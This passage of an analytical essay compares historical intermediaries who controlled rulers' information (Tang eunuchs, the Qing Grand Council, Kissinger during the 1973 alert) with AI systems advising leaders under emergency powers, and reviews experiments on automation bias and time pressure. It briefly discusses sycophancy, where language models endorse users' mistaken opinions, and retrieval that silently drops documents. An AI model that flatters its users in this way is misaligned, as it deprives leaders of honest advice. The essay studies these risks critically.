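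The Qianlong emperor ran political campaigns against his own officials in 1748, after his empress died, and in 1768, during a scare about sorcery. Each lasted less than a year. Bartlett regards them as exceptions in a government that had to run continuously and mostly did so by consensus, in which the emperor and his ministers could limit each other.

The emperor may still have been judging the drafts despite the high approval rate, since subordinates tend to propose what they expect a superior to accept. The campaigns are some evidence that his ministers wrote drafts this way, because officials who had seen colleagues punished had a strong reason to guess his wishes correctly. According to *The Grand Council of the Ch'ing dynasty*, a 2009 historiographical study, the council worked under the emperor's direct supervision and enabled the Qing rulers to expand their powers.

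The two views are compatible if power moved twice, first from the ministries to the palace and then, within the palace, partly from the emperor to the councillors. An emperor could then have gained control over his government while depending more on a few councillors. Whatever share of power the councillors had, they kept it when the emergency ended. The last Dzungar war finished in 1758, and the council lasted until 1911.

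### The American nuclear alert of October 1973

When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, President Richard Nixon was absorbed in the Watergate scandal, which would force him from office the following year. Henry Kissinger had become secretary of state two weeks earlier and, according to the Defense Department's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, was still national security adviser. The adviser normally brings the president the views of several departments, including those that disagree. Kissinger now headed one of these departments, and he also convened the committee of senior officials that met almost every day of the war.

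Henry Kissinger controlled information and access from the first morning of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. An aide woke him at 6:15 with news of the coming attack, and he telephoned Nixon at 9:25, according to the historian Robert Dallek's work on the telephone transcripts, as reported in the newspaper Dawn. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified records, show that Kissinger also urged Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, to keep the president in Florida. The next day Nixon had to ask whether the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had sent a message, and when Kissinger said yes, Nixon had to ask what was in it. The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, did not know that Kissinger had asked the Israelis not to strike first, and he speculated at a meeting that they had started the war and invented a cover story.

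While Kissinger was negotiating a ceasefire in Moscow, Nixon instructed him to arrange for the United States and the Soviet Union to enforce a peace settlement together. The National Security Archive lists documents recording Kissinger's "shock" at the instruction and his refusal to follow it.

On 24 October 1973 Brezhnev wrote that the Soviet Union might intervene alone if Israel did not stop its advance. Kissinger asked Haig whether to wake the president and, in Dallek's account, Haig answered "No". According to a Russia Matters summary of a more recent article, Nixon was reported to be indisposed. Kissinger then called together senior security officials, who put American forces around the world on DEFCON 3, a raised state of readiness on a scale from 5 (normal) to 1 (nuclear war). Quandt (2023), who was acting head of the Middle East office on the National Security Council staff at the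 time, writes in *The October 1973 Arab-Israeli War* that they decided this "without Nixon's direct participation". Nobody had to declare an emergency, because the president commands the armed forces at all times.

Nixon gave a different account in his memoirs, quoted by the Nixon Foundation (2014). He says that when Haig told him about the message, he told Haig and Kissinger to meet and plan a firm reaction, and that he thought the moment called for "even the shock of a military alert". Nixon had an obvious reason to claim the decision, and Quandt warns that the leading participants generally had strong motives to shape the record. Haig's "No" is also hard to reconcile with Nixon's version, though Haig could have spoken to him at another point that evening. But even by Nixon's account, he gave only a general instruction and the officials chose the measure. Nobody can now establish whether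 he would have chosen a different one.

The next morning an intercepted Soviet message seemed to mean that Soviet troops were on their way to Cairo. Kissinger telephoned the Soviet ambassador, who told him that the message concerned a small group of ceasefire observers. Kissinger could check the interpretation with one call to someone outside the American system, but Nixon had no comparable check on Kissinger the night before.

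This time the presidency regained the power. The alert ended within days, and in November 1975 the next president, Gerald Ford, replaced Kissinger as national security adviser with his deputy, Brent Scowcroft. In a memo in the State Department's documentary record, apparently addressed to Kissinger, the writer worried about one man wearing "two hats" and recommended that he let Scowcroft run the staff but keep his own title and authority. The case differs from the Chinese ones because Kissinger's influence grew mainly out of the president's absence and political weakness, whereas a Tang emperor could be healthy and attentive and still be unable to read everything.

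### What happened when an emperor abolished the chancellor

Ford could divide Kissinger's jobs because someone else was available to do one of them. The Hongwu emperor, who founded the Ming dynasty, tried to govern without an intermediary. In 1380 he had his chancellor executed for treason and abolished the office, so the ministries reported directly to him.

The emperor could not deal alone with all the reports that kept arriving from the provinces. According to Niu, this overload led to a new body of palace secretaries, the Grand Secretariat, which took shape over the following reigns. The secretaries read each document and attached a slip with a proposed reply, a practice called *piaoni*. The emperor, who alone could write in red, then either approved the slip or wrote his own answer. Approving was much quicker, because writing an answer meant working through the whole matter again. The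 official *History of Ming* records that the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed. Zhang Tingyu, who presided over the history when it appeared in 1739, knew the work of drafting for an emperor firsthand, as one of the first members of the Qing Grand Council.

The experiment did not fail completely. The grand secretaries never had the old chancellor's formal command over the ministries, and the emperor could dismiss them without dismantling the government. But some later emperors left even the vermilion brush to palace eunuchs, and the secretaries then needed the eunuchs' cooperation. The chancellor's work still had to be done after his post was abolished, and the people who took it over gained much of his influence.

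### Three mechanisms and their AI counterparts

Niu draws a general mechanism from each of three dynasties. The Tang commissioners illustrate control of how documents are routed, and the Ming secretaries illustrate control of drafts. The third mechanism, punishment of dissent, comes from the Qin dynasty in the third century BC. The historian Sima Qian relates that the chancellor Zhao Gao wanted to rebel but was unsure whether the court would obey him. He presented a deer to the young emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials, some of whom said horse to please the chancellor while others said deer. Zhao Gao later had the second group prosecuted, and after that nobody dared contradict him. Sima Qian wrote about a century later, under the dynasty that had replaced the Qin, and the story may have been embellished. It still illustrates how an intermediary who can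 punish honest reports does not need to control the documents.

Niu sees a parallel between the penalties for dissent and the way developers train language models. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. If the raters like agreement, the language model learns to agree, which researchers call sycophancy. Niu cites a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues in which models endorsed users' mistaken opinions. A policymaker who asks about a plan he favours may therefore receive a confirmation that looks objective.

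Sycophantic AI advice is a problem for a leader, but it differs from what Zhao Gao did. Zhao Gao gained power over the emperor by punishing officials who told the truth. A sycophantic system follows the leader's own opinion, so if he changed his mind, the advice would change too. If real authority is measured by how much a decision depends on the adviser, such a system has less of it than a blunt adviser would. The leader keeps control but loses the benefit of advice. Sycophancy could still help the system keep its place, since leaders tend to keep advisers they like.

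Advisers' control over what information reached a leader has a closer parallel in AI. Many AI systems answer questions by first searching a store of documents. The search turns each text into a list of numbers, uses it to measure how close the text is to the question, and passes on only the closest few. The user has no easy way to find out what the search left out. In Niu's example, an analyst asks about economic intervention and receives only papers from one school of economics. The other papers are missing because they scored lower, not because anyone censored them.

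Niu's evidence from government is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as one sign of possible fraud, and it sent the people flagged into strict enforcement and debt collection. Officials could in theory review each file, but the label was nearly impossible to overcome. A parliamentary committee concluded in 2020 that the result was an unprecedented injustice. The algorithm shaped what officials saw, but ministers and parliament had chosen strict enforcement. The Venice Commission, a European advisory body on constitutional law that Niu cites, emphasised rigid rules, weak safeguards and a lack of effective remedies. The scandal is better evidence that citizens lost the ability to contest decisions than that leaders lost control of them.

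An AI-written draft is the modern counterpart of the Ming slip. Checking a fluent draft properly means redoing the work the system was supposed to save, so people who are short of time tend to sign it. Niu adds that an official who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong carries the whole responsibility, while one who follows it can blame the tool. He cites *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an American case in which a lawyer filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The court sanctioned the lawyers after the other side looked for the cases and could not find them. A meeting about a secret military operation would have no opposing counsel to make that check.

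Niu proposes four remedies. Systems would record the documents they retrieved but dropped, with a reason for each, so that auditors could see whether some kinds of report were regularly left out. People approving high-stakes drafts would face a compulsory delay and have to ask for more evidence or write down their reasons. Evaluators independent of the development team could block a system's release. Every recommendation would come with a written case against it and a record of how the disagreement was settled.

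The record of omissions looks the most useful in a crisis, because it takes none of the leader's time and the Tang eunuchs kept no list of the reports they held back. Leaders would probably drop the compulsory delay first. Tang emperors turned to the eunuchs to escape slow procedures, and a modern leader could suspend the delay under the same emergency powers that made it valuable. Niu expects private companies to avoid such pauses and would impose them through procurement rules and regulation, which is sensible for ordinary times.

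### Data from ten countries

Niu also tests one implication of the argument on ten advanced industrial democracies between 2016 and 2024. If administrations with better digital systems absorb their mistakes internally, fewer AI failures should become public as government services move online. He measures failures by whether a country had at least one incident in a given year in the AI Incident Database, which is built from press reports and similar public sources. He measures digital administration with a United Nations index of online public services that runs from 0 to 1. He compares each country with itself over time, allowing for a common trend and using the previous year's index.

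A rise of 0.1 in the index went with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident the following year. The estimate (−1.004, standard error 0.498) falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level. A second model's estimate is significant at that level, but the model can use only the six countries that had some years with incidents and some without. Online services had no clear relation to the number of incidents per head (−0.018, standard error 0.124). Niu describes this last result as covering only cases with a recorded incident, but the table lists 80 observations for it, the same as for the full sample, so the description and the calculation do not seem to match.

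Niu calls the exercise a plausibility probe and interprets the pattern as "a quieter" system, not necessarily a safer one. He concedes that the data cannot distinguish the two, because a government that hides its failures and one that prevents them both have clean records. To support his interpretation, he cites the Dutch scandal and Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically demanded repayment from welfare recipients. Both countries score highly for digital government, yet harm built up for a long time before the public noticed. However, anyone looking for such examples will find only cases that eventually became public.

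Even a strong result would not show a transfer of authority. None of the variables records who made a decision, whether an official checked a recommendation, or whether a government used AI. The incident database also includes failures of private products, which provide no information about ministers. Testing the argument would require records of recommendations, final decisions, and what leaders thought before seeing the recommendations.

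### Schmitt's dialogue on access to the powerful

The Chinese and American cases fit a general claim that the German jurist Carl Schmitt made in a short 1954 dialogue, *Gespräch über die Macht und den Zugang zum Machthaber* (a conversation about power and access to the person who holds it). Schmitt, who had supported the Nazi regime, is best known for his 1922 definition of the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. That definition puts a leader with emergency powers at the centre of politics, but in the dialogue Schmitt points out that the person who decides is still one human being, who tires, cannot be everywhere and depends on reports.

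Schmitt concludes that all direct power is exposed to indirect influence. He says that an anteroom, or corridor, forms in front of every room where someone exercises power, and people compete there for the ruler's ear. Good institutions can bring order to the corridor but cannot remove it. The more power one person holds, the more others fight over access, and the more the people in the corridor isolate the ruler from everyone outside it. A law that gives a leader emergency powers is therefore likely to make people compete harder to brief her.

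A dispute over ministers' access to the king contributed to Otto von Bismarck's fall as German chancellor in 1890. Bismarck insisted on an 1852 order that required Prussian ministers to go through the head of the government before reporting to the king. Wilhelm II, who was both king and emperor, wanted to hear from ministers directly and demanded that the order be withdrawn. Both men understood that whoever controlled the reports would have a large say in policy.

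Schmitt makes a persuasive case that indirect influence exists, but he gives much less information about its size. His corridor to the ruler includes even a secretary who decides whether a president's first meeting is at nine or ten. His premise that a ruler is only one person also explains why the Ming emperor could not do without secretaries. But leaders can open several corridors. Yongzheng read confidential reports that officials sent straight to him, which let him check what the ministries told him. Leaders can also shut people out. On about 8 October 1973 the Israeli defence minister, Moshe Dayan, suggested a demonstration nuclear explosion and wanted the country's top nuclear specialist to brief the security cabinet. Quandt reports that the prime minister, Golda Meir, refused, and that the idea apparently did not come up again.

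An AI system that summarises and drafts for a leader would work in Schmitt's corridor. It could occupy more of that corridor than any human, because one system could read every report and draft every reply. The Ming emperors had to divide that job among several secretaries.

### Where the comparison with AI systems breaks down

The human intermediaries had resources that an AI system lacks. Tang eunuchs survived the plot of 835 because they commanded soldiers, and Zhao Gao could send officials to prison. People who owed the intermediaries a post or a favour also had a reason to protect them. If the intermediaries' power came mainly from such resources, control of documents alone may give an AI system little power, and a leader could end it by choosing a different system. The Grand Council is the best counter-example, because its members had no army and their influence still lasted for generations.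 However, they were senior officials with their own careers and allies.

These go-betweens also had ambitions. Niu describes the eunuchs as filtering reports to suit their private interests, and Zhao Gao was preparing a rebellion. An AI system that drops a document because its wording differs too much from the question gains nothing by doing so. Its errors are less dangerous in that no one is steering them towards a goal, but they are harder to anticipate. A courtier's enemies could usually guess what he wanted and read his reports accordingly. The comparison with human ambition would apply more directly to a misaligned AI.

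Rulers could also punish intermediaries. Daizong had Yu Chao'en killed, and the ruler whom Zhao Gao put on the throne after the deer episode had Zhao Gao killed. Fear of punishment gave intermediaries some reason for restraint, but it did not always make them obey. During the 1973 war, according to an Israeli cable that Quandt quotes, Kissinger told the Israeli ambassador that he himself would be fired if anyone knew how closely they were cooperating. He carried on in secret. A government cannot deter today's AI systems through fear of punishment, but it can switch one off or have the supplier change it, without a conspiracy or an army. This is easier than anything Emperor Wenzong could do, provided that the government can manage without the system.

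People then take the blame. Niu borrows the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who has little control over an automated process but is held responsible when it fails. An emperor could execute the eunuch who had misled him, but if a president dismissed the aide who passed on a misleading AI summary, the system might write the next one in the same way.

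Human intermediaries also had rivals, who told rulers what the intermediaries wanted to hide. Ministers informed against eunuchs, and Schlesinger and Kissinger disagreed in front of others. In October 1973, the false alarm about Soviet troops lasted until Kissinger telephoned the Soviet ambassador, who had his own information. Ministries that used the same AI system could lose part of this protection, because a department checking another's work would tend to repeat its mistakes.

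## Whether a crisis makes leaders rely more on machines

Past rulers turned to eunuchs, councillors or one powerful adviser when ordinary channels were too slow. A president could turn to an AI system for the same reason, but the argument examined here depends on leaders doing so more in a crisis than in quiet times. Governments publish little about how their leaders use AI in emergencies, and researchers have mostly studied related questions, such as how crises change the way governments decide and how people treat a machine's advice under time pressure.

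### Why reliance might rise

A crisis could raise reliance on machines in at least five ways. The most obvious is lack of time. A leader who must answer within the hour cannot commission a study, but an AI system can summarise a stack of reports in minutes. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an adviser gains real authority when the leader has less chance to learn the facts for herself. The volume of information has a similar effect, because a crisis produces more reports than officials can read. However, a system that sorts reports may also add to the volume, because AI systems produce data of their own, which officials then have to weigh and authenticate (Chivvis and Kavanagh 2024, *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*).

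Leaders may also consult fewer people in a crisis, which leaves fewer who might contradict an AI system. But a leader who does this to prevent leaks may also exclude a system run by a private company. Emergency rules can bring such a system in faster. American law lets an agency limit competition for a contract when its need is unusually urgent, and a government in a hurry may skip some testing. Once the system is in use, secrecy reduces the number of people who can check its advice. In October 1973 the defence secretary did not know what Kissinger had asked of the Israelis. If an AI system is cleared for secret material, few alternatives to it may have the same clearance.

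Experimenters have tested time pressure and, less often, heavy mental load. The case for the other three mechanisms (a smaller circle, waived rules and secrecy) rests on reasoning and historical examples.

### Whether crises concentrate power at the top

A leader is overloaded in a crisis partly because decisions move up to her. The psychologists Driskell and Salas write that one of the most frequently cited propositions in research on organisations is that control and decision-making concentrate at the higher levels of a hierarchy under stress. Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed an influential version in 1981, the "threat-rigidity" thesis. They argued that a threatened group takes in less information, lets its dominant members decide, and falls back on responses it has already learned. If that is right, a leader in a crisis would use an AI system mainly if she had used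 it before.

In *Crisis Decision Making: The Centralization Thesis Revisited* (1993), Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin argued that centralisation is only one of several ways governments respond to a crisis, and that decisions can also spread outwards or remain the subject of rivalry between agencies. On this view, a declaration of emergency might give a president sweeping formal powers while governors, generals and hospital managers made many of the decisions in practice. AI systems could still gain authority in such a crisis, but through many officials, who might use different systems and notice each other's mistakes.

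The Gulf crisis of 1990–91 offers some support to both sides. Monten and Bennett (2010), in *Models of crisis decision making and the 1990-91 Gulf War*, found that presidents are most powerful when they set the agenda and choose among options, and that they have more power in crises. Competition between departments diminished in the crisis, but it still best explained how officials drew up the options. Monten and Bennett chose this war because several theories of crisis decision-making ought to fit it, so it cannot show how often other crises follow the same pattern. But it does show that a president can make more decisions personally and still choose from options that other people drew up, and an AI system that mid-level staff used would shape those options.

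Control may also shift from leaders to experts. *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* (Xue, 2022) sets out two competing hypotheses, one that the leader dominates a crisis team and the other that the expert does. If the leader dominates, an AI system gains influence only when she chooses to listen to it, but if the expert does, the team might defer to the system as it would to a specialist, whatever the leader thought of it.

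### Automation bias and the aircraft experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. It can lead a person to act on wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a machine's advice even when the machine is more reliable than they are.

Trusting machines too much and trusting them too little have both contributed to deaths in war. In 2003, two accidents with the American Patriot missile system killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in automatic tracking and identification and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*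 (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

Horowitz and Kahn tested reliance on a similar task with 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten partly hidden aircraft with a limit of ten or seven seconds. In most rounds they then received a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

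Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. Since about half of the suggestions would have agreed with their first answer, they probably switched in nearly half of the disagreements. This may not indicate much trust, because participants were hardly better than chance at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by following an adviser, especially one that has supposedly been tested extensively. A head of government facing an unfamiliar disease may be in a similar position, and her reliance on advice would not necessarily be a bias.

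Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI into one index and estimated the probability that a participant would switch after AI advice. It was 20 percent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 percent for people with a moderate amount and fell to 16 percent for people with the most. Participants also switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave them less time, but they also showed less of the aircraft and always came last, so the experiment cannot show that time pressure was the cause.

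Officers in training relied less on bad AI advice than the public did. In 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, and compared them with the 702 members of the public in the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, the public switched to the AI's answer in an estimated 18 percent of trials when it was wrong, and the cadets in 8 percent, after an adjustment for practice scores and other differences between the groups. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and half-tested advisers.

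Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the gap but do not claim to have shown it. The cadets got 77 percent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, when chatbots had become common.

The paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45 percent figure probably overstates distrust. Only about half of the trials contained correct advice, so people would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count likely includes people who had already given the right answer and kept it.

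### What time pressure does

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, varied time pressure by itself. Online volunteers played doctors to sick aliens, using a set of logical rules and a list of symptoms to choose the best medicine for each patient. An AI adviser recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. Some volunteers worked against two countdown clocks, one for the whole shift and one that allowed 60 seconds per patient. The experimenters counted how often volunteers chose the AI's recommendation when it was second-best or wrong.

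In the first experiment, 159 volunteers worked in alternating shifts with and without the clocks. Among those who saw the AI's advice before answering, this rate was 56 percent with the clocks and 51 percent without them, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.13). The comparison was hard to interpret because people who had worked against the clock kept working quickly after it was gone. This is slight evidence that habits formed under pressure can persist, although the experiment covered only 20 minutes of work.

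The second experiment kept each of its 316 volunteers either with or without the clocks for the full 20 minutes. With the clocks, the rate rose from 41 to 59 percent among those who saw the advice before answering. It rose less, from 36 to 44 percent, among those who had to answer first and could revise after seeing the advice.

Relying more on the AI was a sensible response to time pressure. With half marks for second-best answers, the average score under time pressure fell from 66 to 51 percent for volunteers without any AI, but only from 77 to 74 percent for those who saw the AI's advice first. In the illustrative figures for Aghion and Tirole's model, the leader's results likewise stayed almost the same while her control shrank.

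Time pressure had a smaller effect on experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone and then, after a two-week gap, repeated the task with the estimate of a real image-recognition system beside them. They had ten seconds per image for half of the images. The researchers measured how far each expert's second estimate moved from the first towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption). The average was 0.48 without a time limit and 0.54 with one. Experts with more experience moved less towards the AI's estimate.

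In about 7 percent of assessments, an expert who had been right alone moved to the wrong side of a threshold that matters for genetic testing after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened equally often with and without the time limit. The average miss was 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it, but there were only 19 such cases under each condition, so this difference is at most suggestive. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so ordinary inconsistency between two sittings could also explain some of the changes. As with the alien puzzles, the AI helped on average. Under the time limit, the experts' average error fell from 15.3 percentage points alone to 12.2 with the system.

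| Experiment | Measure of reliance | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien puzzles, first experiment, advice shown first | Matched wrong or second-best advice | 51% | 56% |
| Alien puzzles, second experiment, advice shown first | Matched wrong or second-best advice | 41% | 59% |
| Alien puzzles, second experiment, own answer first | Matched wrong or second-best advice | 36% | 44% |
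| Tissue images, 28 experts | Movement towards the AI's estimate (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Tissue images, 28 experts | Correct judgment became wrong after wrong advice | 7% | 7% |

Other experiments have found conflicting effects. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues that separated the time people had to look at a problem from the time they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's advice. Cutting the time to look did not consistently raise reliance, and cutting the time to reconsider usually lowered it. This is unsurprising, since a person who has already reached a view and has no time to rethink will tend to keep it. A hurried leader may therefore rely on a machine's advice if it reaches her before she has formed an opinion,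 and ignore it if it arrives afterwards.

### Advice from language models

The AI systems in these experiments gave a label, a number or a single recommendation with at most a short reason, but a language model can argue for its advice in fluent prose on almost any subject. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible, and cites an earlier review that concluded people are especially likely to skip independent checks under heavy mental load. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

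Few experiments seem to have combined language models with time pressure, and the effect could go either way. Fluent explanations might persuade a hurried reader who would have questioned a bare number. But a leader can also ask a language model for its evidence and for the case against its own advice, which participants in the alien-doctor experiment could not do. Asking may not help a leader who knows little about AI, since Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, particularly among such people.

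### The Taiwan exercise

Chivvis and Kavanagh's exercise had a setting closer to a real crisis than any of these experiments. In 2024, for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation in Washington, they designed a scenario in which China blockaded Taiwan, and they asked technology and regional experts to work through it. They then offered the experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences.

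The experts did not defer to the AI assistant. They immediately wanted to know more about the underlying system and why it made its recommendations, and to compare those recommendations with the views of the people around the table. The assistant became "just another voice in the process" and first had to win the decision-makers' confidence. Because questioning it took time, Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI could slow decisions down, though they added that slower decisions might be better if the system challenged the group's assumptions.

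This is good evidence that a crisis does not by itself make people trust an unfamiliar system. It is weaker evidence about a familiar one. The assistant was hypothetical and had no record to judge, and the experts knew that nobody would die while they asked questions. But Chivvis and Kavanagh also saw that a group with too much confidence in the system might converge on its view, and that an analyst might hesitate to challenge it, especially when time was short. One expert compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and Kissinger's conduct in October 1973 shows how much influence such an adviser could have.

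Officials have had more practice with AI since the exercise. American commanders reportedly used an AI system extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. A president's advisers in the next crisis will probably know their AI tools much better than the experts in the 2024 exercise knew the fictional system they used.

### Conditions that raise or lower reliance

Familiarity and a good record can lead people to check a system less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a system that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Leaders would therefore enter a crisis giving little scrutiny to a system with a good record on routine questions. The threat-rigidity thesis also supports this, since it holds that people under threat fall back on what they already do.

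People also rely more on AI when they have no other source. The experts in the Taiwan exercise could consult each other, while the pathologists had ten seconds and only their own eyes to go on. A leader may be closer to the pathologists' position than she realises if her human advisers have all read the same AI summary.

Organisations can also require their staff to rely on machines. Kahn and colleagues warn that standard procedures might make military staff trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Training against automation bias would not help, because the staff would be following a rule. A leader with emergency powers could quickly impose such a rule by ordering agencies to act on a system's warnings unless a senior official objected.

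People with more expertise rely less on AI advice. In the nine-country experiment, participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. The alien puzzle results suggest that forming a view before seeing the advice also reduces reliance, and this takes a leader only a few minutes if she already knows the subject. If she doesn't, her provisional view may be worth little, and she might do better to ask a second adviser.

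Higher stakes may also lower reliance. Horowitz and Kahn summarise research in which people grew more cautious about algorithms as the stakes of a decision rose. An emergency both raises the stakes and shortens the time to decide, so the two effects would work in opposite directions. The experiments above can't show which effect is stronger, because nobody in them faced serious consequences for a mistake.

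### From volunteers and officers to heads of government

Horowitz and Kahn justify surveying the public partly because relatively junior military staff, not elites in the White House, would identify aircraft. This supports their experiment as a study of junior staff but limits what it can show about presidents. A president usually has hours rather than seconds to decide, and she can ask for a second opinion. Careful participants could often tell from the wings whether an aircraft was friendly, but a president, however careful, often faces questions whose answers nobody could check in time, such as whether a blockade will lead to war.

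Leaders may also handle pressure better than people in experiments. George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, thought it remarkable that the American and Soviet governments had ended all their confrontations, including those over Berlin and Cuba, without fighting. Luck may explain part of that record, which also includes the October 1973 alert.

Average results are a poor guide to how one leader will behave. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who followed bad advice too often in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half as well, while the personality tests they tried predicted this only weakly. A country has one head of government, so its exposure depends heavily on that person's habits, which voters and even close colleagues may not know. If the curve in the nine-country study applies to politicians, the most susceptible would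 be those who have used AI enough to feel comfortable with it but not enough to know its limits, and many politicians may be in that group.

The results apply best to the people who prepare a leader's briefings. Analysts interpret images, estimate numbers and choose between options under time pressure, much as the participants did. Some West Point cadets will hold such posts, and their lower error rate is encouraging, though their average age was under 23 and older officers may have had less training in AI. If a tired analyst accepts a wrong identification from a machine, the president will probably receive it as the analyst's own finding. The president could then depend on an AI system she has never used, even if she would have questioned it as closely as the experts in the Taiwan exercise did.

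## AI systems as advisers to leaders with war and emergency powers

A president can get advice from an AI system through the analysts who prepare her briefings or by questioning it herself. She makes the decision either way, but an adviser, human or machine, can influence it by choosing which options she sees, framing their risks, predicting how other people will react, or confirming what she already wants to do.

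### How an adviser steers without deciding

In his memoirs, Kissinger described a standard way to control a president's choice. The adviser offers three options (nuclear war, the present policy and surrender), and the president picks the middle one. An AI system could have the same effect without anyone intending it if it drafted one realistic option and two that nobody would choose.

The wording of a risk also affects which option people choose. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described the cautious programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same outcome as letting 400 people die, only 22 percent preferred it.

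An adviser's prediction can settle a decision even if the adviser recommends nothing. Suppose a raid brings a gain of G if the local population welcomes it and a loss of L if the population resists. The president should order it only if the probability of a welcome is above L/(G + L). If L is three times G, the threshold is 75 percent, so an adviser who estimates 85 percent instead of 65 percent changes the decision. But if the president already had good evidence that the probability was 95 percent, the adviser's estimate probably wouldn't change the decision.

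Advice that confirms a leader's view affects her confidence more than her goals. A president who leans towards a raid may go ahead after getting a supporting opinion from an AI system, even if it only restates her own reasoning more fluently. A legislature or court might ordinarily examine the advice before anyone acted on it, but a leader with war or emergency powers can act first.

### Grok and the capture of Nicolás Maduro

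On 1 October 2026 TIME published Eric Cortellessa's *What Trump Has Built*, which described a secret Oval Office meeting in December 2025 between President Trump and Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. An official who was present told TIME that Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy (Cortellessa 2026, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*). At the time, Trump was ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he said carried drugs, according to RTVI's Russian-language summary of the article, *Трамп перед захватом Мадуро встретился с Маском и советовался с Grok*. He asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate.

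On 3 January 2026, American forces seized Maduro and his wife in Caracas and took them to New York. Crowds celebrated, and Trump reportedly thought afterwards that Grok was "ingenious".

This reporting does not show that Grok's answer changed Trump's decision. He asked about a capture, so he already had the option in mind. By then, the United States had imposed a maritime blockade and designated Maduro's government a terrorist organisation, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (2026). The technology outlet TechCrunch said in a headline that Grok had "encouraged" Trump, but TIME's information does not indicate that Grok recommended a capture, according to Antena 3's Romanian report *Înainte de capturarea lui Nicolas Maduro, Donald Trump l-ar fi întrebat*. The account of the conversation also depends on a single unnamed official.

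How much real authority Grok had over the decision depends on what Trump would have done if it had predicted that Venezuelans would rally round Maduro. It had a great deal if he would have called off the operation, and none if he would have gone ahead anyway. Nobody outside the White House can know which he would have done, and Trump himself may not know. It would help to know when he approved the operation and what his intelligence agencies had already forecast. If they had also predicted celebrations, Grok probably added little.

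The answer was also too vague to be very useful. Venezuela has nearly 30 million people, and many of them would celebrate the fall of almost any president. Maduro was already known to be unpopular, because the opposition had published tally sheets from the 2024 election that showed him losing heavily. A president weighing the risks would have needed to know whether the army would fight and who would govern afterwards. The reported answer covers neither question, and it was Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, who took power.

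The episode may matter more for later decisions, because Trump seems to have judged Grok on one easy forecast that came true, which is a poor basis for trusting it on a hard one. According to RTVI's summary, TIME also concluded that the operation taught Trump that boldness succeeds where caution fails, and that the later attack on Iran showed how quickly such confidence can become overconfidence. None of this connects Grok with his decision to attack Iran.

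### The demand for the records

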